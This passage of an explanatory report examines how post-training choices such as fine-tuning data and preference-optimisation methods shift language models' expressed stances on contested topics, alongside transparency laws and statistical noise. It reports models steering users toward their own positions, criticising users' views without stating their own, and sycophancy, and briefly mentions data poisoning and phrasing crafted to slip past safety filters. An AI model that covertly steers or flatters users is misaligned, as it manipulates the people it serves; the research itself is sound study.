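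The public won't normally see this file, which the company gives to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities when they ask. Developers who release their models under a free and open licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk. Every developer has to publish a summary of its training data. Wan and colleagues expect the summary to make companies more open about data, and they designed their indicators to match its categories. But the summary covers where the data came from, so a company can complete it without revealing what it told its raters.

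A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies had signed all of it and xAI had signed part. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document but doesn't require them to. Mistral signed the full code and earned no points on the 34 indicators about data, computing power and training methods. Its score is weak evidence about the law's eventual effect, because the code appeared midway through the scoring and penalties under the Act did not begin until August 2026.

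California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They can redact trade secrets.

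California's AI transparency law doesn't require a developer to describe its example answers, its raters or its reward model. A company could comply fully without disclosing why its model declines to take a side on immigration. That isn't really a flaw, since the law is about catastrophes, but people who hear of an AI transparency law may expect it to cover more than it does.

### Why companies keep quiet

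Companies that withhold information most often cite trade secrets. Anthropic repeated the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that it is kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific, arguing that a competitor could work out its approach from the amount of computing power combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data.

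This argument is stronger for some entries in the inventory than for others. The exact proportions of a data mixture may have taken months of expensive experiments to find, and a rival could copy them in an afternoon. Instructions to raters on how to treat political prompts seem much less valuable. OpenAI published its full rater guidelines for InstructGPT, and Anthropic published excerpts from its own along with about 160,000 comparisons.

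Wan and colleagues reply that the range of scores is too wide for market pressure to explain. IBM disclosed almost everything, and Writer scored 72 without releasing its model's weights, so they infer that openness is largely a company's own decision. This inference probably underestimates the differences between companies. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. IBM shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but Google would have more to lose.

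A second worry is manipulation. Google cited the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants text where a developer will collect it to change how the model behaves. Similarly, a user who knew the exact wording of a safety filter or grading prompt used in post-training could look for phrasing that gets around it. These are good reasons to withhold the exact rule, but not its purpose, the alternatives or the name of the team that decided. Anthropic and Google already make a similar distinction elsewhere. Both cite security when they decline to answer other questions, yet both published enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that question.

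Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer, and companies seldom raise it themselves. Wan and colleagues point to the copyright lawsuits over training data, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and suggest that publishing risk evaluations could help people sue. The same fear could affect what a company writes down, because a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find a memo that records a rejected option and the reasons for rejecting it. If lawyers advise staff to keep such discussions out of writing, choices that would have been recorded but not published will not be recorded at all. Confidential filing with a regulator, as in the EU, helps with concerns about trade secrets and manipulation, but may do little to reassure someone who worries that a court will order disclosure.

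The Index makes some allowance for legal limits. If a contract bars a company from revealing what it paid for licensed data, the company can earn the point by saying so. Anthropic gave only its usual sentence about proprietary information, so it did not earn the point.

Some companies declined to take part. One said it doesn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies also sell to businesses.

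### Why nobody can count the unrecorded choices

Public documents can't show how many post-training choices developers never wrote down. Suppose two developers each made 100 choices and published 20 of them with reasons. The first recorded another 75 in internal files and never wrote down the other five. The second recorded only ten more and never wrote down the other 70. Their public documents could be identical, and an auditor who correctly counted 80 unpublished choices at each still wouldn't know which developer could explain most of its choices.

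In practice, the auditor doesn't know the 100 either. The 25 decisions in the last stage of Apertus's training could be counted because its developers had described that stage so fully. Even there, they published no reason for ten of the decisions. The reasons may be in someone's notes or may never have existed. When a developer publishes less, outsiders have fewer decisions to count, so the most secretive company can appear to have the fewest gaps.

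The wording of a developer's refusal to disclose a choice doesn't establish whether the choice was documented. Anthropic calls the purpose of its data processing proprietary, which implies that a documented purpose exists, but it used the same sentence for more than two dozen indicators, so the sentence is poor evidence that any particular document exists. OpenAI's "not disclosed" implies even less about whether there is a record.

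Published answers can also overstate how much a developer recorded at the time. The companies that wrote their own reports for the Index had four to six weeks, which they used to collect information from different teams. Some of it may have come from old records and some from a colleague's memory of why a filter was there, but both earn the same point.

Raters' judgments are a partial exception, because developers sometimes say publicly that they left decisions to the raters. In 2022, Anthropic said it had let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It released about 160,000 comparisons, which show which answer won in each pair but not how the rater interpreted the word or why they chose that answer.

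## Measuring a change in a model's expressed values

To confirm that a choice is value-laden, a developer or auditor needs a way to score a model's answers numerically and an estimate of how much those scores vary by chance.

### From an answer to a number

Bhatia and colleagues built a measure to track a model's positions through training. They started from PRISM, a public data set with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote about values. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reworded the prompts as questions, and a clustering program sorted them into 22 groups. The researchers kept 11 topics, filtered out questions that didn't call for a value judgment, and drew 50 on each topic, 550 in total. The topics include immigration, abortion, the death penalty, climate action and racism. Because "support" is hardly a reasonable position on racism, results for single topics are more useful than an average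 over all 11.

The model under test writes five answers to each question, with some randomness in its choice of words. GPT-4o then acts as judge. It reads the question, the answer and the name of the topic, and chooses between support, neutral and oppose. The label refers to the topic and not to the wording of the question, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration. The researchers don't keep only the judge's choice. They take the probability it gives to each of the three labels, rescale these to add up to 1, and average them over the five answers and then over the topic's 50 questions:

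$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]_{s\,\in\,\{\text{support},\ \text{neutral},\ \text{oppose}\}}$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer from the model with parameters $\theta$, and $p(s \mid x,y,T)$ the judge's probability for stance $s$. The result is a list of three numbers for each topic. Drift magnitude is the change in one of them between two checkpoints, $t$ and $t'$:

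$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

A companion measure, drift time, is the fraction of a training stage that passes before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest level.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model after SFT gives five answers to one immigration question, and the judge assigns these probabilities:

| Answer | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
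| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Suppose the average over all 50 immigration questions is 0.30 support, 0.60 neutral and 0.10 oppose. After preference optimisation it is 0.42, 0.46 and 0.12. The drift magnitudes are then +0.12, −0.14 and +0.02. They always add up to zero, so a rise in support means a net fall across the other two. A report should give all three to show whether the model became less neutral or less opposed to immigration.

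Drift is the change produced by one training run. To find the effect of a choice, the developer has to compare two runs. If one recipe raises support by 0.12 and another, starting from the same model, raises it by only 0.07, the choice between them changes support by 0.05.

The measure depends on the judge, GPT-4o. Two of the researchers reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers and agreed with 92% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate could be between about 85% and 96%, and people who see a verdict before judging an answer themselves may be inclined to accept it. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases, which makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's largely cancels errors that affect both equally, but it might not cancel errors that depend on style, because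 post-training changes style too.

A bigger weakness is that the neutral label covers both answers that lay out each side and refusals to discuss the subject. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. If a developer's filter turned refusals into balanced answers, people asking about immigration would get very different responses, but the measured drift would be zero. Labeling refusals and balanced answers separately would fix this.

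### What each kind of test misses

Most tests of model values are simpler and use multiple-choice questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from American opinion surveys on which most Democrats choose one answer and most Republicans another. Its agreement score is the number of model answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either majority. A model that matches Democrats on 120 questions and Republicans on 60 scores 0.67, and a score of 0.5 means the model matches both equally often. The test needs no judge and is cheap to repeat.

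Forced-choice questions make a model take a position it might never volunteer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an earlier spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither option. It also describes disagreement about the effect of forcing a choice. One group found that answers drift towards random choice once it corrected for the order and labels of the options, another that cultural effects grow when the model can answer freely, and a third that forced and free answers mostly agree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, adds that agree-or-disagree scales can pick up a tendency to agree with any statement. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that some published tests sample only one answer per question. A model that supports immigration in 60% of its answers could then appear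 to support it or not, depending on chance.

Free-form answers are closer to what users see, but the prompts can still be artificial. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared real prompts with templated ones, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", and with prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real examples. People ranked the model-written prompts about as realistic as the real ones and the templated prompts lower. Language models distinguished the templated prompts much more sharply than people did. The templated and model-written prompts also produced different estimates of the same model's stance, most visibly when the user was supposed to be neutral. Chalkidis did not test whether recognising an artificial prompt changes a model's answer. If it does, the questions that Bhatia and colleagues used are probably less affected than templates, because people wrote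 the originals, although GPT-4o tidied them up.

Neither format covers what a model does as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict but the instructions don't mention the conflict. For each task, psychologists checked two reference solutions, one for each value, and a judge model scores the agent's actions against them. When the researchers gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the value profiles differed markedly between the two formats. The software that connects a model to its tools also shifted the scores. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave in everyday tasks, finds that earlier work scoring models on values or traits has not linked the scores to what agents do.

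| Test | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Cheap, repeatable, needs no judge | Refusals, balanced answers, and whether the model would raise the position unprompted |
| Free-form answers | Close to what a user reads | Small differences that the judge cannot see, and anything the model does beyond writing |
| Agent tasks | Records actions | Opinions that never affect a task, and the model's share of a result that also depends on the software around it |

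Free-form answers are the natural main test for the immigration question, and forced choice is a useful second test because it takes little effort to run. An agent test would matter more for a model that sorts visa applications.

### Following the user or pushing a side

Users often reveal their opinions when they ask for advice, and a model can agree with them or steer them towards its own position. A test that ignores the user's opinion cannot distinguish between these responses. If half the questions lean towards open borders and half towards closed ones, a model that agrees with everybody and a model that answers at random might both score 0.5 support and 0.5 oppose.

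Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, separated them with 220 contested questions and six models. They first forced each model to choose a side, six times per question, and called the more frequent choice its position. In fresh conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other then asked for help thinking the question through. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score favours the model's own position. If $a$ is the score when the user agrees with that position and $b$ the score when the user disagrees, then

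$$m = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The average, $m$, is the model's "own influence", and $d$ is the "ask influence", or how far the reply moves with the user. Suppose a model picks open borders when forced to choose. If it scores +3 with a user who favors them and −3 with one who doesn't, $m$ is 0 and $d$ is 3, so the model follows the user. If it scores +3 and +1, $m$ is 2 and $d$ is 1, and both users get replies that mostly argue for open borders.

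When the researchers asked for an argument for a given side, all six models complied almost perfectly, with an average $d$ of 3.87. This task resembles a common industry test of political even-handedness, which all six would pass. The models differed when the user wanted help thinking. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 moved towards its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. These two look the same on both scores, and an auditor with only the free-form replies would have missed a difference between them. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

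Across all topics, the model one-sidedly criticised the user's view in 46% of replies when its own position was the opposite, and in 16% when its position was the same. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's view, the model did not present any view as its own.

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training, deliberately or not, sets how far a model steers its users. They infer this by elimination, since every model could argue either side. They compared finished models from different companies without varying the training, so they can't tell which choice was responsible. They also used only one English prompt template for each kind of request, and no people checked the judges' scores. Even so, a developer could run the same test on two versions of one pipeline. For example, raters who reward agreeable answers might raise $d$ without changing the average stance on immigration.

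### Seed noise

Seed noise is the variation between training runs caused by the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any added parameters. Until developers know how large this noise is, they can't attribute a difference between two models to the recipes used to train them.

Safety scores can differ substantially between models trained with the same recipe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models on harmless instructions, five times per recipe, and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds carried out 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers, because scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model repeatedly.

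Adding test questions does not remove the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek with three different seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item benchmark. The usual error bar for a test of that size is ±3.4 points, but it accounts only for chance in which items are included. The spread between runs was 7.7 points, roughly twice the error bar and larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written.

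These two studies measured harmful compliance and accuracy, and noise in one measure does not reliably predict noise in another. In the Greek runs, the share of reasoning in Greek was the same under all three seeds while accuracy varied. The best figures for values come from Liu and colleagues, who repeated the training of three models along five training paths with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, with a median of 0.033. OLMo-2-7B had both the lowest standard deviation, after SFT followed by DPO, and the highest, after a path that added GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, between SFT and DPO.

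An effect can also be distinguishable from noise while its size remains uncertain. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes training that was meant to change only a model's style. Stereotyped answers rose under all three seeds, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, so the largest increase was about twice the smallest. Other effects are much larger than the variation between seeds. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), two data sets produced a gap of 0.38 on a measure of bias inside the model, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.013 and 0.024.

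### Whether a difference of 0.05 could be noise

The two invented recipes differed by 0.05 in their support for immigration. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, and suppose the developer trains each recipe with $n$ seeds and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the recipes are equivalent, a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors occurs 5% of the time. With one run each, that threshold is 2.77 times $\sigma$, the same rule that *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies to speech models. The table gives the probability that noise alone would produce a difference of at least 0.05, using the lowest, median and highest $\sigma$ from Liu and colleagues. Their agreement score differs from the stance measure, so these probabilities are only a guide.

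| Standard deviation between seeds | One seed per recipe | Three seeds | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.033 | 28% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.076 | 64% | 42% | 14% |

With typical noise, a difference of 0.05 between two single runs is very weak evidence of a real change. With three seeds, the same difference falls just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and with ten it clearly passes. With the highest noise, it falls short even with ten seeds.

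The table understates the difference needed with three seeds, because it assumes that the developer already knows $\sigma$. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. A developer who estimates $\sigma$ from three runs of each recipe and gets 0.033 would need a difference of about 0.075.

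Not being fooled by noise is also a lower bar than reliably finding an effect that exists. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the approximate number of seeds per recipe as

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes two seeds per condition at the lowest noise level, ten at the median and 49 at the highest. Few developers will train 98 models, half with a filter and half without, to learn whether that filter matters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in models, notes that even comparisons across a handful of seeds are rare because of the cost. It is more realistic to estimate the noise once for each training stage, with as many seeds as the budget allows. Effects of 0.3 will stand out even with few seeds. An effect of 0.05 from single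 runs should usually be logged as "not distinguishable from noise" rather than "no effect".

### Values or answers to test questions

These calculations would not be much use if the scores had little to do with values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers that deal centrally with aligning AI to human values, selected from 576 that cite four influential papers. Of the 94, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, yet 90% treat values as measurable. 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% don't say whose values the model should follow.

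The 79% figure is uncertain. Two people read each paper, and they agreed on this question only 75% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.22. The sample also ends in 2024 and favours highly cited papers. But the criticism would still hold unless the true figure were far lower.

Bhatia and colleagues define a model's values as the positions behind its answers. Smart and colleagues would probably call this definition "thin", their word for an account that leaves out the social setting in which people hold values. People who value hospitality towards strangers show it in how they vote, whom they take in and what they give up, whereas a model gives up nothing by writing in favour of immigration and may write something else when the format changes. On this view, the tests measure only answers to test questions.

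The best reply is to accept most of that objection, because an auditor of post-training doesn't have to show that a model holds values as a person does. The term "expressed values" refers only to patterns in the model's answers, which a developer's choices can change. If one recipe leads the model to argue for open borders more often than another does, people who ask about immigration will read different answers because of the developer's choice.

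The reply holds only if test answers resemble the answers users get, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, a model's forced choices helped predict which users it would criticise in a different conversation. In the three models whose internals they could inspect, they could also read the chosen side from internal activity, and pushing that activity the other way reversed the advice in two. So forced choices are connected to advice, at least in those models. The results from Dong and colleagues are a reason to test agents separately before extending this finding to them.

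Training can change how a model handles a test without changing its opinions. Liu and colleagues trained their models on survey questions with numbered options. When they reversed the order of the options in the test, the apparent effect of the training data usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer certain numbers. A developer who used only the original order would have mistakenly reported a political shift, and extra seeds would only have made that shift look more certain. Asking the same questions in free form would probably have exposed the mistake, and it takes very little compute compared with a training run.

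## Testing the effect of training data and algorithm

Bhatia and colleagues compared two SFT data sets on four base models: Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 at 4 and 8 billion. They then continued training with three preference optimisation methods. Because they changed one part of the pipeline at a time, their results are more direct evidence of how developers' choices affect values than comparisons of finished models from different companies.

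### Two data sets for supervised fine-tuning

The two SFT data sets were WildChat, whose English part provided about 256,000 training examples, and Alpaca, which provided about 47,000. An older OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca examples by extending 175 written by people. Each model went through its data set three times. The table shows how the smaller Llama model's stances on four topics changed from those of the base model.

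| Topic | WildChat: support | neutral | oppose | Alpaca: support | neutral | oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Climate action | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

On immigration, training on WildChat instead of Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.37 and lowered support by 0.27. The larger Llama model gave almost the same result, with neutral shares rising by 0.36 and 0.01. These differences are several times larger than the typical variation between random seeds.

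The stances in the data explain most of this. Bhatia and colleagues searched both data sets for examples that resembled their test questions and had GPT-4o label the stance of each. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The models roughly took on the prevailing stance in their examples, but support for the death penalty fell slightly after training on Alpaca, even though the Alpaca examples were mostly supportive overall.

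The difference in dataset size probably doesn't explain the result, though WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca. The WildChat model's neutral share on immigration was close to its peak at the first saved checkpoint, after training on about 64,000 examples. The Alpaca model trained on about 140,000 over its whole run, counting repeats, and its neutral share hardly moved.

Most of WildChat's neutral examples are refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote them. OpenAI's decisions about when GPT-3.5 should decline a question therefore reached a Llama model through a public data set, and nobody training the Llama model had to make that choice or even notice it. A log entry that reads "SFT data: WildChat" would not reveal this, so the entry should also name the model that wrote the answers. Ai2 may have been thinking only of quality when it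 replaced answers from GPT-3.5 with answers from GPT-4.1 for its Olmo 3 chat model, but the change could foreseeably have affected how often the model takes a side.

### Preference optimisation on ordinary data

For the next stage, Bhatia and colleagues started from the WildChat version of the smaller Llama model and trained it on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 answer pairs rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They used PPO, DPO and a newer method called SimPO, whose loss is

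$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so the method compares the average log-probability per token of the winner and the loser. The margin $\gamma$ is the lead the winner should have over the loser. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model to keep the new model near its starting point.

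The researchers conclude that preference optimisation on such data causes "minimal to no value drift". Their figures support this better for some topics than for others. The table compares the change in the neutral share during SFT with the change each method made afterwards.

| Topic | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
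| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The general conclusion holds for abortion, where no method undid more than about a sixth of SFT's effect. On climate action, however, SimPO raised support by 0.27, reversing nearly all of SFT's effect, and PPO raised support by 0.20. An auditor who relied on the general conclusion would have skipped a stage that changed the model's answers on climate about as much as SFT did.

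Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to what they call a low value gap. In most UltraFeedback pairs, the winning and losing answers take nearly the same stance and differ in style or tone, so the ratings contain little information about which stance to prefer. They also found a low value gap in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons, and training on it also left stances mostly stable.

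But a low value gap doesn't explain why support for climate action rose by 0.27. Raters may have marked down refusals as unhelpful. A model that had learned to decline would then start answering, and its answers on climate might be mostly supportive. This explanation fits PPO and SimPO, where support rose by about as much as the neutral share fell, but not DPO, where the neutral share fell by 0.10 and opposition rose by the same amount.

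The differences between methods also matter for the inventory. With the same starting model and preference pairs, support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO and by 0.01 under DPO. Bhatia and colleagues do not mention repeating runs with different seeds. But even with the highest seed noise that Liu and colleagues measured, a standard deviation of 0.076, a gap this large would appear between two equivalent recipes less than 2% of the time. The choice of method therefore seems to affect a model's values even when the training data is not about values.

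### The same pairs under three algorithms

Bhatia and colleagues built their own preference data to widen the value gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to their 11 topics and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer supporting the topic and one opposing it for each prompt. In one version of the data, the supportive answer was always marked as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. For immigration, the table shows the change in the stance that the training favoured.

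| Starting model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-3-4B after WildChat | Support | −0.04 | +0.56 | +0.07 |
| Qwen-3-4B after WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Model after Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Model after Alpaca | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

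The first four rows match the researchers' summary that PPO largely keeps the stances from SFT, DPO changes them most, and SimPO has a smaller effect than DPO. A developer who switched from PPO to DPO for convenience could shift the model's answers on immigration by half the scale without changing the data.

The last two rows don't fit the summary. When training favoured opposition, PPO moved the Alpaca model further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The largest PPO shift was 0.54, on economic and social policy. Bhatia and colleagues print identical figures for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B in this condition, so at least one set is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model the numbers describe. If the figures are correct for either model, whether PPO preserves values depends on the SFT data used before it.

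They also report that DPO strengthens a stance more when SFT has already made it likely. Llama's results on immigration are consistent with this, with 0.53 for support and 0.46 for opposition. The evidence across all topics is weaker, since in six of the 11, DPO towards opposition moved Llama further than DPO towards support. This is partly because a stance that is already common can't become much more common.

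Following common practice for each method, the researchers gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of DPO's larger effect. They also varied SimPO's margin and found that it made little difference. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the learning rate matters less to an auditor than to a theorist, because developers usually adopt a method along with its customary settings. The log should still record both the method and its settings, so that nobody later attributes an effect of the learning rate to the loss function.

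Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed all this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the Llama model trained with DPO towards support for immigration scored 55.5%, and the one trained towards opposition scored 54.8%. A team that chose between them by benchmark score would have relied on a difference of less than one percentage point, even though the two models gave very different answers on immigration.

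### Whether a user can still get the other side

A change in default answers might matter less if users could easily override it, for example by asking for the case for closed borders. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether such requests still work after one-sided training.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions, which made 12 SFT runs per model. They then asked new questions, both with no guidance and with an explicit instruction to answer according to one end of the dimension.

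After training on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. They did so equally on questions about work and family, which the researchers had excluded from training. As training continued, the models became worse at following instructions to take the opposite side. When they failed on a multiple-choice question, they gave the trained answer regardless of which side the prompt had asked for. This ability declined later in free-form answers, and some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

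A model might fail in this way because it declines to follow the instruction or because it can no longer identify which answer fits. Dierking and colleagues checked by asking the models to identify the answer that expressed a given side. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to identify the answer, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. Further training on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left most default answers unchanged. A developer could therefore keep a particular default without taking the alternative away from users, but would first need to test whether the ability had been lost.

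Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided and do not present it as representative of commercial practice, where many objectives compete. Their study still adds a test that the stance measure lacks. Two versions of a model could both answer neutrally on immigration by default, while only one could write a fair case for either side when asked. Running the same questions once with an instruction to support and once with an instruction to oppose would distinguish them.

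Bhatia and colleagues reported the surprising result that smaller values of beta kept a model closer to its reference in DPO, whereas in PPO larger values did so, as theory predicts. The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini by Dierking and colleagues also agree with theory, because with the number of steps fixed, the model lost more steerability when it was tied more loosely to its starting point. Neither experiment settles the disagreement. Dierking and colleagues also define beta as the inverse of the usual quantity, so a larger value in their work means a looser tie. A log entry such as "we raised beta" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the formula.

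### How much pretraining has already settled

Some researchers think that pretraining, the first phase of training, determines most of a model's dispositions and that post-training only selects among them. If so, an auditor who concentrates on post-training is examining the wrong phase.

The mathematics of preference optimisation supports a version of this view. The model that exactly maximises the objective with a reward model and beta is

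$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, so it can't introduce an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. It can still change the probabilities of other answers greatly, as in the earlier example, where a beta of 0.1 raised the neutral answer from 20% to 99.9%. But a very rare answer can stay rare. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in a million times, and that answer scores 1 higher than all the others. With a beta of 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but the new model still gives it only about 2% of the time.

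Pretraining limits what later stages can easily bring out, but on most contested questions a base model already produces supportive, neutral and opposing answers at substantial rates. Value-laden choices in post-training select among these answers. SFT is less restricted by pretraining because it can train a model on answers the base model would hardly ever write.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* offers the most direct experimental case for the influence of pretraining. It studies cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction data sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Similar biases in models that shared a base would point to pretraining as the source,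 while similar biases in models that shared a data set would point to the instruction data.

Pretraining affected the models' biases more than instruction data did. On average, the bias profiles of models with the same base were 11% closer together than those of models with different bases, while the profiles of models with the same instruction data were 4% closer than those of models with different instruction data. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained, so it does not depend entirely on the main experiment's training method, which adjusts a small set of added parameters.

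The groups were only loosely separated, however. On a standard measure from −1 to 1, where 1 means sharply separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The two base models also have different architectures, which may account for some of the effect attributed to pretraining.

In the stance results of Bhatia and colleagues, by contrast, the data mattered more than the base model. WildChat pushed both Llama and Qwen towards neutrality on immigration, and Alpaca pushed both towards support. The results probably differ because the training examples demonstrate some traits openly and leave others out. WildChat contains thousands of refusals for a model to imitate. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan is likely to contain a consistent pattern of answering differently when a prompt mentions mortality instead of survival, so training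 on them leaves that tendency mostly unchanged. This explanation is untested, but it gives developers a rough way to guess which traits a data set will change.

The base model has some influence even on stances. With the same SFT data, preference pairs and DPO settings, opposition to immigration rose by 0.46 in Llama but only 0.16 in Qwen. When the pairs instead favoured support, the two models shifted by almost the same amount. The effect of a preference data set on one base model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for every other.

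Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion without new evidence, falls between these cases. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked it across 741 checkpoints of 30 models, from early pretraining to release. In each trial, the model read a short account of something a person had done. The researchers then inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as though the model had given it. A user disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers measured how much more often the verdict changed after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

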